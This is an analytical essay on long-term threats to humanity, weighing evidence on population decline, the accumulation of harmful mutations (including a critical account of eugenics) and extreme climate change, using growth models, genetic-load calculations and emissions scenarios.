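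There is no obvious negative feedback that makes people have more children as the population falls. Cheaper housing might encourage them to, but people in shrinking countries tend to leave the countryside for cities with good jobs, where homes stay expensive. People in richer places also generally have fewer children. Birth rates might recover if the decline made everyone much poorer, but that would be an undesirable way to solve the problem.

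Their best evidence is in the opening chapter, published by Literary Hub as *After the Spike*. It counts 26 countries with good records where women's average lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 at some point since 1950, and none has returned to a level that would stabilize its population. Using lifetime births strengthens the evidence because the more common *total fertility rate*, which adds up one year's birth rates across all ages, dips when women merely postpone having children.

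Still, the 26 failures count as fewer than 26 independent tests, because these countries went through many of the same changes at about the same time, including the spread of reliable contraception and of paid work for women. The record also covers only a few generations of mothers. It is good evidence against a quick automatic recovery, but weak evidence about the year 2300.

Spears and Geruso argue that even if a recovery comes, each decade of delay leaves the eventual stable population 8% smaller. A century of delay would leave it less than half as large.

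### Jones's model of ideas and growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out what a shrinking population would do to living standards. In his model, ideas differ from other goods because everyone can use the same idea at once. A larger population finds more ideas, and each person benefits from all of them. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, describes the growth of knowledge with this equation:

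growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, N is the number of people, and α is a constant for how good they are at finding ideas. λ measures how much extra people help, and a value below 1 means they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Knowledge grows faster when more people are looking for ideas, and more slowly once they have found the easy ones.

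When population is growing, the extra people can make up for the increasing difficulty, and incomes can keep rising at a steady rate. When population shrinks by a constant percentage η each year, both forces slow growth down. Future growth then adds up to a finite amount, and income per person levels off at

y* = y₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where y₀ is income today and g is the current rate of growth from new ideas. (This assumes that income rises in proportion to knowledge.) Jones sets both g and η at 1% a year. A 1% annual decline is roughly what 1.55 children per woman would produce. Using estimates of how quickly research has become harder, he finds that income would level off at 60–90% above today's. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at about 2.7 times today's.

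Jones says that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level, but those figures apply to a population falling by 0.5% a year. At 1%, his equation gives 49 to 73 years. The slower decline leaves people richer in the end, with 1.9 to 2.5 times today's income instead of 1.6 to 1.9 times.

Jones calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate as the population gradually vanishes. Nobody in the model becomes poorer than people are now, but they miss the growth they would otherwise have had. The stagnation comes from continual shrinking. If the population stabilized at any size, even a small one, people would keep finding ideas and incomes would keep rising, though ever more slowly.

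But stabilizing the population may be harder than it sounds. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, even the best possible policy may lead to stagnation and decline if society waits too long to adopt it.

The model counts everyone in N as a source of ideas, but only a small share of people do research, and that share can rise. If λ is 1, doubling the share would offset about 70 years of a 1% decline. Billions of people have had little chance to become scientists, so the share could double more than once. But a rising share only postpones the result, because it can't exceed 100%. Machines that could do research without people would remove the link between population and ideas.

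Jones is also careful to present the implications of negative population growth "were it to occur", and he mentions one reason it might not last, which is that some groups still have very large families.

### High-fertility groups

Jones's example is Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If such a group maintains its birth rate and its children stay in the group, it will eventually outnumber everyone else. A group of one million that doubles every 20 years would grow 10,000-fold, to 10 billion, in 13.3 doublings, or about 266 years.

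If the other 10 billion people have 1.5 children each, the group outnumbers them after about 200 years, and total population never falls below 1.8 billion. If the group also doubles only every 40 years, the low point is about 520 million, reached about 310 years from the start. So one small community could prevent most of the decline, but only if it grows very fast for a very long time.

How fast it grows depends on the number of children per woman and the share who stay. The table again uses 30-year generations and a replacement rate of 2.1:

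| Children per woman | Share who stay | Doubling time | One million becomes 10 billion in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | 20 years | 265 years |
| 7 | 60% | 30 years | 399 years |
| 4 | 85% | 43 years | 574 years |
| 3 | 85% | 107 years | 1,420 years |
| 7 | 30% | No growth | Never |

Evidence on how many people leave such groups gives the argument some support. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. With seven children per woman, about 70% of children would have to leave before the group stopped growing.

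Children who stay in the group may still choose to have smaller families than their parents did, and this is the bigger problem. The Hutterites, a related group who live in communal farming colonies, averaged more than ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century and about half that by the end of the century. In Quebec, fertility fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to below two in the early 1970s, though most people still called themselves Catholic.

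The 266-year figure is also an extrapolation, with the same weakness as Ehrlich's. Ten billion people could not live as the Amish do now, on farms and small businesses surrounded by a much larger economy. The group would have to change its way of life as it grew, and might then have smaller families. But there are many high-fertility groups, and new ones can form. The claim that population will keep falling for centuries requires every one of them to stop growing.

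### Inherited differences in family size

A similar process could work within ordinary populations. Before reliable contraception, wanting children had little effect on how many children people had, because wanting sex was enough to produce them. Now that people can choose, those who strongly want children will have more of them and may pass on the desire through genes or upbringing. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in a 2019 paper, *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*, and concluded that future population would be larger than the UN expected.

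An example of a shrinking population from Spears and Geruso can be used to estimate how quickly this might work. In it, 19% of adults have no children, 21% have one, 43% have two, 13% have three and 4% have four. The average adult has 1.6 children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.3, because large families contribute more children. If people inherit a tenth of that difference, fertility rises by about 0.07 children per generation and reaches replacement after seven generations, by which time 10 billion people would have become about 3.7 billion. If they inherit a fifth, reaching replacement takes about a century, and the population falls to about 5.6 billion.

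These figures assume that nothing else changes, which has not been true so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023 and found that fertility trended downward in 219. Qazinform gives the average fall as about 0.06 births per woman each year, or nearly 1.9 over a generation. That is more than ten times the inherited effect, so selection could already be happening without showing up in national birth rates. Fertility can't fall that fast for much longer, since many countries are already near one child per woman. Once it levels off, even a small inherited effect could begin to matter.

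### Policy and new technology

Governments in several of the 26 countries have tried to encourage births, and none has got back to replacement. Their policies may have had some effect, since birth rates might have been lower without them. But going from 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman requires a permanent increase of 40%, and Spears and Geruso admit that nobody yet knows how to achieve that.

A smaller increase would still slow the decline. Raising fertility from 1.5 to 1.6 lengthens the halving time from 62 years to 76. Societies can also influence the outcome without coercion. Women in France and South Korea are equally free to choose how many children to have, yet the French birth rate is more than twice as high. Government policy can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two countries also differ in working hours, housing and attitudes to marriage.

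Technology could help, but Spears and Geruso doubt that it will reverse the decline automatically. Artificial wombs would spare women pregnancy, but not the years of childcare that follow. Machines that took over much of that work might help more. Longer lives would raise the population at first, since more generations would be alive at once, but each new generation would still be smaller than the last. With 1.5 children per woman, doubling the lifespan would delay the decline by about 62 years. The effect would be larger if women could also have children later in life and wanted to.

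### A near peak and a distant collapse

The argument partly meets the time test, because many people now alive will see the population peak, and an older population will create problems before then. The United Nations expects people aged 65 or over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. Fewer workers will then have to support more pensioners. But these problems come from ageing, and societies can partly manage them through later retirement or higher productivity. The falls to a few billion people or fewer are one to three centuries away.

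On the theory test, the arithmetic is secure, but the explanation of why people have children is weak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered housing costs, economic insecurity, changing norms and smartphones, and found that none of these alone could explain the worldwide fall in fertility. They suggest that modern life makes large families more expensive and childlessness easier, but they call this speculative. Without a better theory, nobody can say whether fertility will settle at 1.8, 1.5 or 0.9 children per woman, and the first table shows how much difference that makes.

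The limits test casts the most doubt on the most extreme version of the claim. High-fertility groups and inherited preferences are both plausible limiting factors, but they work over the same centuries as the decline, so they are unlikely to prevent a peak or a substantial fall. They would have a good chance of stopping the fall before the population reached a few hundred million, though I would not rely on either alone.

 

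A fall to 346 million also requires fertility to stay near 1.5 for ten generations, a period in which family sizes could change greatly. Ten generations ago, Malthus had not been born, and nobody had seen a whole country choose small families.

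## The accumulation of harmful mutations

Some biologists worry more about the genes future people will inherit than about how many people there will be. Lynch (2016) estimates in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* that an average newborn has about 100 mutations, or changes in DNA, that neither parent was born with. Most do nothing, but nearly all the rest are harmful, because a random change to something that already works rarely improves it. People who carry harmful mutations have slightly fewer surviving children on average, so natural selection gradually removes the mutations from the population.

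*Genetic load* is the gap between a population's average fitness and the fitness of the best possible genetic makeup. *Fitness* here means the expected number of surviving children, not health or strength. In 1950 the geneticist Hermann Muller explained how load builds up, using an example that Maxwell (2024) repeats in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*. A delivery company that buys two trucks a year and keeps each for three years will have a fleet of six. If the trucks lasted twice as long, it would have twelve. Harmful mutations likewise accumulate until as many leave the population as enter it, and weaker selection lets each one last longer.

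If a mutation arises at rate u per generation and lowers its carriers' fitness by a fraction s, its frequency settles at about

frequency = u / s

A mutation that does half as much harm becomes twice as common, so the total harm to the population stays the same. Mutation load, the resulting loss of average fitness, therefore depends on how often harmful mutations arise and hardly at all on how harmful each one is. If each person receives an average of U new harmful mutations, and their effects multiply, average fitness settles at e^(−U) times the maximum, or 37% of it if U is 1. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* gives a cautious estimate of 2.1 for U, which would put average fitness at 12% of the maximum.

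Humans can survive with numbers this low because the maximum belongs to an imaginary person with no harmful mutations, and real people only compete with each other. Harvard Medical School's *Natural Selection Against Disease-Causing Mutations in Humans is Ongoing* adds that the effects of damaging mutations depend on each other. If they do more harm in combination, selection can remove several at once.

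### The argument from relaxed selection

Muller argued that medicine and comfortable living keep harmful mutations in the population by helping their carriers survive and have children. He estimated that the existing load of mutations already reduced fertility by about a fifth, so the 2.3 children in an average Western family were the survivors of about three conceptions. If the load doubled, only 1.8 would survive, and the population would eventually die out. The geneticist Bruce Wallace later objected that human birth rates are not fixed in this way, especially where people use birth control. A couple who lose a pregnancy can often try again.

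James Crow, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin, returned to the argument in 1997. He thought the problem was real, but compared it to a population bomb with a much longer fuse. Michael Lynch, then at Indiana University, put a number on it:

100 new mutations × 1% of them harmful × 1% of fitness lost to each = 1% of fitness lost per generation

All of these inputs except the first are uncertain. Lynch estimates that 1–10% of mutations are harmful and uses 1%. The figure of a 1% loss of fitness from each mutation comes largely from experiments on other organisms. In an earlier paper, he estimated the loss at up to 5% per generation. Zimmer (2010), in *The Origin of the Future*, described this as a forecast of a devastating decline in health. But the formula assumes that selection has stopped completely, which Lynch calls an extreme situation that only the most technologically advanced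 societies are likely to reach.

He checked his estimate against an experiment on mice with faulty DNA repair. Their mutation rate was 6.7 times the human rate, and their offspring per mating fell by an average of 3.35% per generation over 20 generations. Dividing by 6.7 gives 0.5% per generation for humans. Maxwell objects that this experiment raised the mutation rate instead of relaxing selection. It did both, because the researchers mated brothers with sisters, which leaves little genetic variation for selection to act on. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how much damage mutations do when selection can't remove them.

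### How long the decline would take

Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) describe a better mouse experiment in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*. They bred 55 lines of a standard laboratory strain by brother–sister mating for 21 generations, which took about seven years. They also froze embryos near the start and later raised them for comparison. Litters in the inbred lines grew 13.5% larger during the experiment, presumably because laboratory conditions changed, but they were 3.6% smaller than the litters of mice raised from the frozen embryos at the same time. That is a loss of 0.22% per generation, or about 0.38% in humans, who have a higher mutation rate.

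This result's confidence interval includes zero, and its other end corresponds to about 1.2% per generation in humans, so the experiment can't rule out Lynch's 1%. Chebib and colleagues expect the true figure to be well below 0.38%. Inbred animals inherit two copies of many harmful mutations. People usually inherit only one copy, which does less harm, and this difference alone could halve the estimate.

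With 30-year generations, the different rates give these results:

| Loss per generation | Basis | Lost after 100 years | Lost after 1,000 years | Time for fitness to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lynch's high estimate | 16% | 82% | 400 years |
| 1% | Lynch's main estimate | 3% | 28% | 2,100 years |
| 0.38% | Mouse experiment, adjusted to humans | 1.3% | 12% | 5,500 years |
| 0.19% | The same, halved for single copies | 0.6% | 6% | 10,900 years |

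A loss of 5% per generation would be a serious problem within a few centuries, but it is about four times the upper end of the range from the mouse experiment.

The table also overstates what people would experience, because it shows how they would fare without modern medicine and comforts. Lynch considers a case in which medicine removes 90% of the harm a mutation does, so that s falls from 1% to 0.1%. The mutation eventually becomes ten times as common, but takes about 700 generations, or 21,000 years, to get halfway to that level.

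Applying that case to every mutation in his estimate gives a rough picture of the whole process. People start with about 100 harmful mutations each, and average fitness is 37% of the maximum. Medicine immediately raises it to 90%. After a thousand years, people carry about 130 harmful mutations each and fitness has fallen to 88%. The roughly 30 extra mutations lower fitness by only about 3% with medicine, whereas they would lower it by about a quarter without it. Fitness takes tens of thousands of years to fall most of the way back to 37%.

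The hidden loss would matter if the medicine disappeared. If a disaster destroyed modern industry in the year 3000, the survivors would be less able to live without it than people are today. This would make such a disaster somewhat worse, but it is no reason to expect one.

### Fitness and harm

*Taking Exception to Human Eugenics* (Roth and Wakeley, 2016), a reply to Lynch, argues that fitness in present and future environments is what matters. If a mutation no longer leaves its carriers with fewer children, it does not reduce their fitness. The paper quotes Crow's question about bad eyesight, which may have been dangerous in the Stone Age: "Who worries about having to wear spectacles?" Maxwell gives the example of type 1 diabetes, which used to kill children and now has much less effect on how many children a person has.

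Lynch answered that conditions such as hereditary cancers and psychiatric disorders do harm in nearly every environment. He is right, but a condition can do harm with little effect on fitness. A cancer that develops at seventy causes great suffering and has almost no effect on fitness, while people with well-treated diabetes can have as many children as anyone else and still find it a burden. The critics have therefore shown that Lynch's 1% does not measure how much worse off people will be, but they have not ruled out that people will be worse off.

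A better measure would be the extra illness and treatment. If these grow in proportion to the number of harmful mutations, the example above implies an increase of about 30% in a thousand years, or 0.03% a year. Medicine has improved much faster than that. Lynch himself reports that the American death rate from heart disease fell by about 60% in forty years, while the incidence of the disease hardly changed.

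### Whether selection has relaxed

Far fewer children die than in Muller's youth, so selection through early death must be weaker. Roth and Wakeley doubt that selection as a whole has weakened. They point out that the share of American women in their early forties who had no children rose from 10% in 1976 to 18% in 2008, so family size still varies a lot. They also note that 30–40% of conceptions end in miscarriage, and that genetic abnormalities cause at least half of these miscarriages. *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* (van Oosterhout, Marcu and Immler, 2022) suggests that selection against genetic load may contribute to the loss of up to nearly 90% of fertilized eggs.

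Neither of Roth and Wakeley's points is decisive. Differences in family size remove harmful mutations only if people who carry more of them have fewer children, and many people are childless for unrelated reasons. Miscarriages mostly remove embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes, whereas Lynch is concerned about mutations with slight effects.

More direct evidence comes from the children of older fathers, who inherit more new mutations. A father of 40 passes on about twice as many as a father of 20. Ruben Arslan and colleagues studied four Western populations, one of them from the twentieth century, and found that children of older fathers had lower survival and reproductive success. They concluded that selection still acts against harmful mutations. Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and Fernandes (2018), in *Mutation accumulation is still potentially problematic, despite declining paternal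 age*, replied that selection may be too weak to stop these mutations from building up.

Counting harmful mutations in people born in successive decades would show whether they are accumulating. In *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically*, Arslan's group wrote in 2018 that they knew of no study that had done so. The change would be hard to detect because each generation would add only a few harmful variants to the many that each person already carries. Maxwell cites an estimate of 12,000–13,000 per person, most with tiny effects.

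### The claimed decline of intelligence

Lynch is especially concerned about the brain, because thousands of genes affect how it works and a mutation in any of them might damage it. According to Popular Science's *Are People Getting Dumber?*, the geneticist Gerald Crabtree thinks an Athenian from 1000 BC would be among the brightest people alive today. Lynch cites Crabtree's work as suggestive but controversial. Maxwell replies that the work provides no independent support, because Crabtree assumed that mutations were reducing intelligence and then estimated by how much.

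Intelligence could also decline without new mutations, through the inherited differences in family size that might one day end a population decline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. He noted that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If this continued for long enough, humans might evolve to be more fertile and less intelligent.

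Bostrom gave several reasons for setting the worry aside. Intelligence test scores had risen dramatically over the past century, though he cautioned that it was not yet settled whether this reflected real gains in important mental abilities. He also expected that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health. Even without these developments, he thought natural genetic change was too slow to have a significant effect before "other developments will have made the issue moot."

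In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues measured the genetic change in Iceland. They gave about 130,000 people born between 1910 and 1990 a score based on genetic variants associated with staying longer in education. People with higher scores had fewer children, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only some of the relevant genes, so they thought the full genetic decline could be two or three times as fast.

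One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points. Even if the genetic decline carried over fully into test scores, which it would not, scores would fall by at most about 0.45 points per decade. In many countries, average scores rose by about 3 points per decade during the twentieth century, at least six times as fast.

But the rise in scores doesn't cancel the genetic change. It came from causes such as schooling and nutrition, and it has stopped or reversed in several rich countries. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores had fallen even between older and younger brothers, so genetic differences between families can't explain the fall. If better conditions stopped raising scores and a genetic decline of 0.45 points per decade continued for a thousand years, the total loss would be a disastrous 45 points. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on something else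 intervening in that time.

*The Dysgenics Objection to Longtermism*, a 2024 paper in *Futures*, argues that a decline in intelligence could weaken the case for giving priority to the distant future. According to a summary in the blog post *A highly controversial perspective on the future decline of human intelligence*, future generations could become less intelligent and so have a lower moral status, and their interests would then count for less. The argument requires a large decline that nobody stops and the premise that moral status depends on intelligence. I find that premise hard to accept within the human range, since few people think that someone's suffering matters less because they are less intelligent.

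### The link with eugenics

Muller thought the only way to avoid a return to harsh natural selection was "purposive control over reproduction". He was recommending eugenics, though he avoided the word. Lynch recommends no such policy, though he asks what it would take to start a serious discussion of the problem. Maxwell reports that Teicher (2018), in *Caution, Overload*, traced the idea of genetic load to German eugenics.

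Roth and Wakeley remind readers that similar statements by leading geneticists in the 1920s and 1930s led governments to adopt eugenic policies, and that the Nazis later used the same ideas to support genocide. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilized about 400,000 people, and American states sterilized more than 60,000. This history is a good reason to demand strong evidence from anyone who proposes to act on such claims, though it doesn't make the biology wrong.

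Those policies also could not have solved the problem Lynch describes. In his account, everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and nobody can identify most of them by their effects. Preventing a small group from having children would leave nearly all of these mutations in the population.

### A slow problem and faster remedies

The argument has fairly good theoretical support. Geneticists agree that most mutations with any effect are harmful and that weaker selection lets harmful mutations build up. The theory gives much less support to any particular rate of accumulation, or to the claim that lost fitness makes lives worse.

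The argument is weakest on time frame. The expected loss of fitness over the next century is a few percent at most without treatment, and the large losses are a thousand years or more away. Lynch writes that a decline of a few percent in a century is similar to the rate of global warming, but fitness and temperature have no common unit, and climate change is already doing measurable harm.

The problem's distance in time matters more because people don't seem to need to act early. The remedy could work much faster than the problem grows. Lynch calculates that if accurate screening kept a fifth of the population from passing on a mutation that reduces fitness by 1%, the mutation would eventually become 21 times rarer, with half the decline occurring in about three generations. In his other example, half the buildup takes 700 generations. At present screening works only for mutations with large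 enough effects to detect, but Roth and Wakeley expect geneticists to identify many more. Parents could make these choices without the coercion that eugenic programs used.

This also makes Bostrom's appeal to "other developments" more convincing than it would be for most problems. People could excuse neglecting almost any slow harm by arguing that something faster will come along, so the argument should include a plausible candidate and some reason to think it will arrive in time. Here the candidates include better treatment, embryo screening and gene editing, and there are centuries for at least one to succeed. These are also the main limiting factors. Selection is another, since it strengthens again if mutations start to do harm that medicine can't prevent.

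Bostrom added that such scenarios would need a closer look if technological and economic progress slowed substantially. Jones's model of a shrinking population describes such a slowdown, but people in the model keep the knowledge they already have, and existing medicine is enough to hide most of the effects of new mutations for thousands of years.

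## Extreme climate change

Lynch compared the gradual loss of fitness from mutations to the pace of global warming, but warming is much easier to predict. Climate scientists can calculate the likely rise in temperature from a given quantity of carbon dioxide to within about 40%, using physics that dates back to the nineteenth century. They have much less basis for judging whether that rise could bring down a civilization.

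### Climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its preindustrial level and stayed there. The extra gas would trap about 4 watts per square metre (F), and the planet would warm until it sent that much more heat to space. If the Earth sheds λ more watts per square metre for each degree it warms, then

climate sensitivity = F / λ

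If only the temperature changed, λ would be about 3.2 and the sensitivity would be 1.25 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too. Together these feedbacks reduce λ, so the planet has to warm further to shed the same heat.

Because λ is in the denominator, very high warming estimates are harder to rule out than very low ones. A λ of 1.6 gives 2.5 °C, 1.2 gives 3.3 °C and 0.8 gives 5 °C, so each equal decrease in λ raises the temperature by more than the last.

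In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of each feedback, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. All three are hard to reconcile with a climate sensitivity below 2 °C, and past climates provide the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C. The team estimated a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a similar range in 2021, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

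Two studies from 2026 revise this in opposite directions. The Pliocene, about three million years ago, had roughly as much carbon dioxide in the air as today, and recent reconstructions put it at about 4 °C warmer than preindustrial times instead of 3 °C. Taken at face value, that suggests a sensitivity of nearly 5 °C. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) found in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* that the Pliocene's smaller ice sheets and different land surface caused extra warming in the North Atlantic and Southern Ocean. This reduced low cloud there and amplified the warming in a way carbon dioxide alone would not. After correcting for this and for a similar effect in the last ice age, they estimated the sensitivity at 2.8 °C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C.

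The other study, *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity* by Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, used satellite observations of clouds and concluded that clouds amplify warming more than most models suggest. When they put their figure into Sherwood's calculation, the central estimate rose to 3.35 °C and the 90% range became 2.5 to 5.0 °C. The range widened slightly even though they had measured the cloud effect more precisely, because a smaller λ magnifies the remaining uncertainty. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) also reports that climate models with low sensitivity don't match satellite measurements.

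The two teams revised different parts of the same calculation, so combining their revisions would probably give an answer near 3 °C again. They disagree more about the worst case, with upper limits one degree apart.

### From emissions to temperature

The temperature in a given year is easier to predict from total emissions up to that point. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But as emissions mount, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of them, and the oceans also take up heat less readily. These effects nearly cancel, so warming rises almost in a straight line with the total ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

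People had already warmed the planet by about 1.3 °C at the start of 2024. If they emit another E trillion tonnes by 2100, then

warming in 2100 ≈ 1.3 + 0.45 × E

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven emissions scenarios that climate modellers have just agreed on for their next round of simulations. In the Medium scenario, governments keep their 2025 climate policies and add no new ones. According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, this adds 2.81 trillion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that means 1.3 °C of further warming, for a total of 2.6 °C. The IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne gives a total of 2.1 to 3.1 °C.

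| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (trillion tonnes) | Warming from the formula | Warming in Hausfather's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low | 0.31 | 1.4 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Low | 0.67 | 1.6 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.6 °C | 2.9 °C |
| High | 3.82 | 3.0 °C | 3.3 °C |
| SSP5-8.5 (the old extreme) | 7.6 | 4.7 °C | 4.7 °C |

Hausfather's figures are mostly higher because his model includes methane and other gases, as well as the loss of air pollution that now cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. The exact match in the last row is partly luck, since the straight line starts to overestimate the effect of carbon dioxide at very large totals.

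The conditional claim that a given amount of carbon emissions produces a roughly predictable amount of warming has excellent theoretical support. A forecast of warming also requires an estimate of future emissions, which depend on politics and the price of energy.

### How much carbon people could burn

For about a decade, much research on climate damage used an emissions scenario from 2011 called RCP8.5, or its successor, SSP5-8.5. In RCP8.5, yearly carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario's designers meant it as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless described it as "business as usual". In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable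 coal for RCP8.5.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 by pointing out that its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real ones. But this is the same weak test that World3 passed, because the scenarios had barely diverged by then. RCP8.5's later decades depended on a huge expansion of coal, but coal use has since levelled off, and solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheap. Van Vuuren's team now calls emissions that high implausible and has left them out of the new set of scenarios.

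Current policies lead to about 1.7 °C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5 did. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that better policy and technology account for about 0.7 °C of the difference, because the average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5 °C of warming. The remaining 1 °C comes from using RCP8.5, which was never likely, as the baseline.

Price limits fossil fuel use much more tightly than supply does. In 2015 Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins estimated that burning all known reserves would release about 2.9 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that burning all resources, including those too expensive to extract now, would release about 11 trillion. Emissions in the High scenario exceed the first figure but stay far below the second. As with copper, people are more likely to switch from fossil fuels to something cheaper than to run out of them.

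Van Vuuren and colleagues also judge High plausible only on the assumption that climate change does no damage to farming or the economy. They asked modellers to leave out such damage so that other researchers could add it later without counting it twice. Serious damage might reduce emissions, but this would be no more comforting than famine limiting population.

Cutting emissions without ever reaching zero mostly delays extreme warming. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C in the Medium scenario at about 3% by 2100 but 25% by 2150. In the High scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about 60%, and the chance of passing 5 °C is 20%. Older projections often stopped at 2100, which made these risks easy to overlook.

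### Whether carbon dioxide could cause a runaway greenhouse

The most extreme climate claim is that carbon dioxide could set off a runaway greenhouse and turn the Earth into a planet like Venus. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that a wet atmosphere can radiate at most 282 watts per square metre to space. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. With a steam atmosphere it would absorb about 294, because steam absorbs sunlight. That is more than it could radiate, so if the oceans ever boiled away, the Earth might stay in that state even under the present Sun.

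Goldblatt's team thought that greenhouse gases could trigger a runaway greenhouse in theory, but that human emissions were probably insufficient. Ramses Ramirez and colleagues took this result to imply a threshold of about 100 times today's carbon dioxide level. In 2014 they redid the calculation with a more consistent method. In their basic model, which had no clouds, carbon dioxide could not cause a runaway at all. Even if the threshold of 100 times were right, reaching it would take about 310 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 30 times what all fossil resources could supply.

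A less extreme result, from a 2016 simulation by Max Popp and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. They modeled a planet covered entirely by ocean. At about 1,520 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly four times today's level, changes in the planet's clouds warmed the sea surface to more than 57 °C. Unlike the simulated planet, Earth has continents and seasons, and it has probably had about that much carbon dioxide before. Around 50 million years ago it was 10–16 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, with a slightly fainter Sun, and it eventually cooled. The climate scientist James Hansen warned in a 2009 book that burning all fossil fuels could start a runaway greenhouse effect, but he and his colleagues concluded in 2013 that no plausible human emissions would do so.

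Limiting factors rule out a Venus-like climate, but carbon dioxide emissions could still make the planet far too hot for many people. In Katarzyna Tokarska's 2016 simulations, emitting about 18 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 6.4–9.5 °C.

### Carbon-cycle feedbacks and tipping points

Other factors could increase the harm from burning a given amount of fossil fuel. The land and oceans currently absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, but warming weakens this absorption. The Global Carbon Project estimated in 2025 that this weakening accounts for about 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960. The World Meteorological Organization reported that the concentration rose by 3.5 parts per million between 2023 and 2024, the largest yearly increase since modern measurements began in 1957, although natural variation contributed.

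Frozen Arctic soil also releases carbon as it thaws. The IPCC's central estimate is about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming. At 3 °C, the soil would release about 200 billion tonnes, equal to five years of present emissions, which would add roughly 0.1 °C. This is a small addition to the warming, at least this century. The new climate models will show the range of possible outcomes better than the old ones because most will calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, while earlier scenario runs used concentrations set in advance.

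A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own, often irreversibly. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by researchers at the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs had already passed their tipping point, which it estimated at about 1.2 °C of warming. The same year, Chris Stokes and colleagues argued that even 1.5 °C is probably too warm for the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, and that a safe level may be closer to 1 °C.

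Scientists are less sure about the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the circulation weakened but did not stop. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that ran well past 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. A weak, shallow circulation survives in both studies, so the results conflict less than they seem to, though people in northern Europe would notice the difference.

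Clouds could produce the biggest jump in global temperature. Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a patch of the low cloud that shades subtropical oceans and found that it broke up above about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which would add about 8 °C of warming. SSP5-8.5 comes close to that level by 2100, but the High scenario would reach only about 915 parts per million even if all its carbon dioxide emissions stayed in the air. The case against RCP8.5 therefore also makes this tipping point less of a concern, at least this century.

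Cooper and colleagues' lower estimate of climate sensitivity assumes that the West Antarctic ice sheet remains. They warn that if it disappeared, the cloud changes that amplified Pliocene warming could begin to operate again.

### This century and later centuries

Global warming meets the time-frame test better than the earlier cases because it is already doing harm. Researchers attributed more than 60,000 deaths in Europe to heat in the summer of 2022. The IPCC now rates the risks at any given level of warming higher than it used to, so a lower temperature forecast does not mean proportionally less damage.

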